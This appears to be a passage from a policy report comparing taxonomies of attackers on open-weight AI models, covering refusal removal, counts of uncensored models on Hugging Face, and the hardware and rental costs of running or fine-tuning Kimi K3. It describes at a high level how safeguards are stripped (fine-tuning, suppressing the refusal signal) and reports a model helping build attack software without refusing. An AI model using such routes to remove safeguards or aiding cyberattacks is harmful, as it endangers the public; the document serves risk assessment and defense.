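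The gpt-oss attacker fits F4 well, but that is weak evidence for the boundary, because Zhang used the gpt-oss study as one of the examples when checking that level.

The placement at S4 reveals a larger problem for open-weight models, because the level does not distinguish training that removes refusals from training that improves capabilities. Zhang includes in it everyone who changes a model's weights, whether by ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, deleting the signal linked to refusals, or training a model from scratch. Someone who runs a published program to remove refusals for $30 therefore gets the same rating as OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team.

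Zhang says the levels are roughly cumulative, but a person can run that program without being able to build the automated workflows of S3. Each profile also describes only one attacker. To represent both a skilled team that publishes a retrained model and a novice who uses it, an assessor has to write two profiles and explain how they are connected.

### Whether two assessors would agree

Zhang checked the taxonomy against 13 conditions from a published method for building taxonomies and judged that it met them all. One condition is that the levels of an attribute must not overlap. The approximate headcounts do overlap, since a team of 4, 12, 30 or 100 people fits two levels, but an assessor can usually choose between them by looking at how the team works.

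Zhang did not have different people rate the same attacker and compare their answers, so the reliability of the ratings is unknown. Three of the twelve ratings in the worked examples conflict with the descriptions beside them, which is a reason to doubt it. The rating for the graduate researcher's knowledge is also debatable. Zhang chose P3, but many people with graduate training in a laboratory science can do experiments and solve problems independently, which is P4.

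If two assessors agree on each of the six attributes 80 per cent of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on the whole profile only about 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶). At 90 per cent agreement per attribute, the figure rises to 53 per cent. Many of the disagreements would be by a single level, but one level of AI skill can separate someone who uses a chatbot from someone who runs an uncensored model at home.

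Zhang supports the case for shared attributes with a study of how rating agencies score companies on environmental, social and governance issues. The scores from six agencies had correlations of only 0.38 to 0.71. The agencies' different choices of attributes explained 38 per cent of the divergence. A common list would have removed that part, but the other 62 per cent had other causes and would have remained.

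The taxonomy is therefore more convincing as a way to describe a test than as a plan for testing. Filling in six fields takes little time, and any blanks, like those for the gpt-oss attacker, show readers what the assessor has left out. Even a disputed rating is easier to challenge than the label "well-resourced". Running a separate test for each profile takes much more work. A developer could realistically repeat a trial as large as Hong and colleagues' for only a few profiles, and would have to justify which ones it chose.

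### Audits and a public registry

Zhang proposes that companies use the six attributes in two documents they already publish. In its safety policy, a company would give full profiles of the attackers it worries about. In the report that accompanies each new model, it would explain how every evaluation dealt with each attribute.

An independent body would then audit the company in two stages, much as auditors certify a firm's quality management under the ISO 9001 standard. The auditors would first check that the policy covers all six attributes, and would repeat this check whenever the company changes its attacker profiles. For each major release, they would then check that the company had tested the model against the attackers in its policy.

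The same body could keep a public registry of profiles and results, without the details that might help an attacker. Readers could search it for levels that nobody had tested. Zhang compares the registry to the American Economic Association's, where economists record the design of an experiment before they know the outcome.

In the hypothetical pathogen example, the developer could publish the hobbyist's result and withhold the funded team's. If it had registered both attackers in advance, readers would know that a result was missing.

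Registration would not stop a company from choosing a weak attacker. An auditor can confirm that staff tested a model against [S2, P1, C1, I1, F1, T2] and still have no authority to say that the list should have included a stronger attacker. Zhang does not name an organization to run the system, estimate its cost, or specify how much risk is acceptable. The plan also starts from published safety policies, which several major open-weight developers lacked at the time of Zhang's survey.

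Zhang ties the second audit to the release and to the report published alongside the model. If auditors find only then that a company tested the wrong attacker, it is too late to withdraw open weights. An open-weight developer would therefore need the audit to finish before publication.

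## Four tiers based on what attackers can do to the weights, November 2026

Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework (Tse et al.) sorts attackers mainly by what they can do with a downloaded model, from running it unchanged to retraining all of it. Unlike RAND's levels, the tiers were written for open-weight models, so assessors don't have to adapt them for an attacker who already has the weights. The framework covers only models that come close to the most capable ones in a dangerous field. It accompanies a more general framework that Concordia AI developed with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

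### Ordinary users to developer-sized teams

The second tier refers to a node, a single server that usually holds eight chips when people use it for large AI models.

| Tier | What they can do with the model | What they have |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary users** | Run it without changing the weights | Existing software for running models, published prompts that get around refusals, other ready-made bypass tools |
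| **Skilled developers** | Fine-tune it, for instance with LoRA, or edit it | One node and publicly available tools |
| **Professional teams** | Fine-tune all the weights, edit the model, build agents, optimise the whole system | Engineering capacity |
| **Well-resourced actors** | Not stated separately | Technical expertise, private data, and money and computing comparable to a developer's team |

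Tse and colleagues give no budget, headcount or length of time for any tier. The single node is the only boundary an assessor could measure. "Comparable to a developer team" covers a wide range, since one developer may spend about $5 million on a training run and another hundreds of millions.

The top tier includes private data, but some attackers with such data lack the tier's other resources. A ransomware gang with a collection of its successful attacks, for example, would have the top tier's data but the second tier's computing power.

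The tiers are not based on how much people know about the field in which they could cause harm. A virologist and a teenager who has never studied biology are both ordinary users if they run a model unchanged. The tiers therefore rank people by their ability to modify a model but don't show what they could achieve by using it.

### From tiers to a release decision

The tiers form part of a larger judgement about whether to release a model. The general framework sets "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. To decide where an open-weight model stands, Tse and colleagues consider four things together:

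- The deployment environment is where people use the model and who oversees them.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm. The four attacker tiers belong here, alongside accidents and misbehaviour by the model itself.
- Enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm, for example because DNA suppliers check their orders.

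A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Tse and colleagues describe this as a holistic judgement and give no formula, so two assessors could agree about the attackers and still disagree about the release. Resilience is particularly hard to apply because published weights reach every country. A developer would have to decide whose defences to count, and an attacker might order DNA from wherever the checks are weakest.

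The tiers help explain why Tse and colleagues set lower capability thresholds for open weights. A company that publishes weights gives attackers in all four tiers access to them and can't revoke it later, so an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They don't specify how much lower, but suggest that thresholds could rise if the community becomes good at finding and countering threats.

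They also want assessors to measure what a well-resourced actor could get out of the model by fine-tuning it. An assessor who does both could count the same danger twice. Suppose a closed model may score at most 60 on a test, and fine-tuning by a strong team adds 8 points. The developer of an open-weight model could test it before fine-tuning and set the limit at 52, or fine-tune it first and keep the limit at 60. A model that scores 50 before fine-tuning and 58 after it passes either way. It fails if the developer compares the 58 with the limit of 52, because that counts the 8 points twice. The lack of monitoring could still justify a limit somewhat below 60, but that reduction needs its own figure.

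The result places a model in one of three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model only if the risk from uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions would also be acceptable. Yellow calls for restricted or gradual release, and red for suspending the release. As an example of gradual release, Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI could choose who used the model until the weights became public.

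### Stripped models in circulation

Tse and colleagues consider the interaction between the tiers more important than any single tier. A professional team or well-resourced actor can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, and an ordinary user then only has to download it.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts such models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. The researchers searched in several languages, used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates they found, and identified 12,360 repositories (pages that hold files) connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets. The study counted repositories, so the same weights may appear more than once.

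The compressed copies outnumber the originals by more than two to one. They matter for the tiers because they need less memory, so more people can run them. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that include an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. Someone who installs one of these applications may not have to choose a model.

People download these models in large numbers, though the exact figure is uncertain. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models and cybercrime, found 11,598 of them on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The average is a poor guide to a typical model because the tenth most popular had more than 2.5 million downloads, so the top ten account for at least 14 per cent of the total. One person may also download a model more than once, and *Economies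 of Open Intelligence* (2025) notes that Hugging Face's public counts are less precise than its internal figures, which remove duplicates.

Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5 per cent of the 11,598 models as violating its content policy. The flag marks a page as unsuitable for some audiences, so it would do little to stop a determined user.

The number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Growth in the total since then is harder to measure because researchers count in different ways. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper searched only for "uncensored" and "abliterated" and put the total at about 7,000, which is fewer than the other study had found months earlier.

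These counts are strong evidence that people share models without refusals, but they are no evidence that anyone has published a model retrained to help with weapons. Removing refusals may still be enough to cause concern. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after its release. An ordinary user who downloads one of these versions and connects it to a web browser may get most of the improvement in biology that OpenAI's staff achieved.

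Tse and colleagues may also overestimate the skill needed for the stripping. They assign it to the top two tiers, but for small and medium-sized models it can cost only tens of dollars, which puts it well within reach of a skilled developer.

### Kimi K3 and the single node

The ease of redistribution seems at odds with Tse and colleagues' other claim, that the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a good test. (It is no longer Moonshot's newest model, since TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports the release of a successor in November.)

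Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored in a four-bit format, which comes to 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter. The actual download is somewhat larger. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives it as 1.56 terabytes, and Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, measured the files at 1,560.94 gigabytes. The difference is plausible because such formats also store scaling factors, and developers often keep parts of a model at higher precision. The download would take about a day and a half over a 100-megabit connection, so its size would stop few people.

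Memory is a greater obstacle. K3 consists largely of 896 "experts", separate parts of the network, and uses only 16 of them for each token. About 104 billion parameters are active at a time, which greatly reduces computing but saves little memory, because the next token may need different experts and the computer has to keep all of them loaded.

| One node with eight chips | Total memory | Room for K3's weights? |
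|---|---|---|
| 80 GB each | 640 GB | No; the weights need 20 such chips |
| 141 GB each | 1,128 GB | No |
| 288 GB each | 2,304 GB | Yes, with 743 GB to spare |

These sums cover only the weights, and a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, gives instructions in *Kimi-K3* (2026) for setting K3 up on two nodes of 141-gigabyte chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes the model as barely fitting on one node even with the newest of the three chips. Hyperstack ran it on 32 of the 80-gigabyte chips, well above the minimum of 20.

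Two skilled developers with "single-node compute" could differ considerably in which models they can run, since one may have 3.6 times as much memory as the other. The boundary also moves when chipmakers add memory, because a developer with no new skills can become able to run K3 by replacing an old node with a new one.

Training K3 takes more hardware than running it. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 12-hour reinforcement learning run on 64 chips in 16 nodes. The run used LoRA, which Tse and colleagues list among the tools of a developer with one node, so using LoRA doesn't guarantee that a job fits on one node. Simple anti-refusal training might need fewer chips, because in reinforcement learning the model has to generate answers as well as learn from them.

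Fine-tuning all the weights is harder still. A common rule of thumb is that it takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the weights and the values stored about them during training. For K3 that is 44.8 terabytes, or 156 of the 288-gigabyte chips. This requirement separates skilled developers from professional teams well, because few people outside an organisation have 20 connected nodes.

Other methods need less hardware. Suppressing the internal signal for refusal involves no training, so someone who can run K3 might be able to remove its refusals on the same node. The calculations also assume that all the weights are stored in the chips' own memory. Moonshot AI's *deploy guidance* for Kimi K2.6, an earlier model with a trillion parameters, describes dividing the work between AI chips and ordinary processors, and also covers LoRA fine-tuning. An attacker who can wait longer for answers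 may therefore be able to use a cheaper machine.

### Renting, hosting and shrinking large models

An attacker can rent the chips. Hyperstack's 32 chips cost $64 an hour, so the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur would pay for about 15 hours with K3. That may be enough for someone who has a list of questions about a pathogen. A group carrying out many cyberattacks might want to run the model around the clock for a month, which would cost about $46,000.

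Expertise is still a barrier for renters, but a smaller one than it sounds. Hyperstack had K3 answering questions eleven minutes after starting the software and has published a guide to the process. Its staff are professionals, so an amateur would take longer, but could ask an AI agent for help.

Training is available for rent too. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, which is open to the public, lets customers fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* offers reinforcement learning on all the weights of Kimi K2.5, but only to selected customers. A skilled developer who uses such a service gets the computing power of a professional team, and the company handles much of the engineering. But the company can inspect the training data or turn the customer away, which it could not do if the customer owned the chips.

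Someone else can also run the stripped model and sell access to it. The host would need substantial resources, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving many users, according to Northflank (2026). A well-resourced actor would therefore control the model, as Tse and colleagues expect, but ordinary users could still do harm with it because they would need only an account.

For some purposes, attackers would not have to remove K3's safeguards first. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) reports that in a preliminary assessment by British and American government testers, the model helped develop attack software and did not refuse. If that result holds up, the main barrier to ordinary users using K3 for hacking is the hardware needed to run it.

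Compression has brought smaller models to home computers, but it is unlikely to do the same for K3. K3's weights already use about four bits each. Cutting them to two bits would probably make the model less capable, and the file would still be about 780 gigabytes, which would take ten 80-gigabyte chips to hold. A well-resourced group might do better by training a small model on K3's answers and publishing that. The small model would have only some of K3's abilities, but anybody could run it.

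Whether redistribution or concentration matters more therefore depends on whether an ordinary user can run the stripped model. gpt-oss-120b fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, so once somebody publishes a version without refusals, it hardly matters how capable its maker was. For K3, concentration is a fair description of attackers who need to retrain the model or use it privately for months, but a poor one of those who need it for an afternoon or can buy access from a host. An assessor who relies on a model's size as a safeguard should estimate the cost of renting the hardware briefly, and repeat the estimate as chips improve.

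### Fine-tuning and agent building

Tse and colleagues also disagree with Zhang about which skills are harder. Zhang's scale of AI skill ranks changing a model's weights above building automated workflows around it. Tse and colleagues put public fine-tuning tools in their second tier and agent engineering in their third, so the two systems can rank the same people in opposite orders.

| Person | Zhang's level of AI skill | Tse and colleagues' tier |
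|---|---|---|
| Removes a model's refusals with a published fine-tuning program | Expert (fourth of five) | Skilled developer (second of four) |
| Builds a complex agent around an unmodified model | Advanced (third of five) | Professional team (third of four) |

Both orders are defensible because the labels "fine-tuning" and "agent building" each cover easy and hard work. A beginner can connect a model to a search engine, but building an agent that works reliably for days takes experienced engineers. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by separating people who use public tools from teams with engineering capacity. They list model editing in both tiers, presumably because it also ranges from easy to hard.

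Recent results support their order for routine fine-tuning. The best agent in the original PostTrainBench study averaged 23.2 per cent. By July 2026, Moonshot had reported 36.6 per cent for K3 and 34.3 per cent for Z.AI's GLM-5.2. Moonshot ran K3 on different chips, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the original scores. Still, someone with an open-weight agent can now give it much of the work that is supposed to distinguish a skilled developer from an ordinary user.

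Neither system separates anti-refusal training from capability training. Tse and colleagues come closest by distinguishing LoRA from fine-tuning all the weights, but LoRA can improve a model's performance as well as remove its refusals, so an assessor who knows only that an attacker used LoRA can't tell whether the model became more compliant or more capable. In the run that LMSYS described, K3's score on a mathematics competition rose from 13 problems out of 30 to 23. Part of the gain may have come from learning to finish within the limit on answer length, since answers that ran over counted as wrong.

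The order of the skills affects which tests an assessor runs. An assessor who follows Zhang's scale might fine-tune the model only when imitating the most skilled attackers, and use prompts and added software for the rest. One who follows Tse and colleagues would fine-tune it even when imitating the second-lowest tier, which is closer to what people already do with models that fit on one node.
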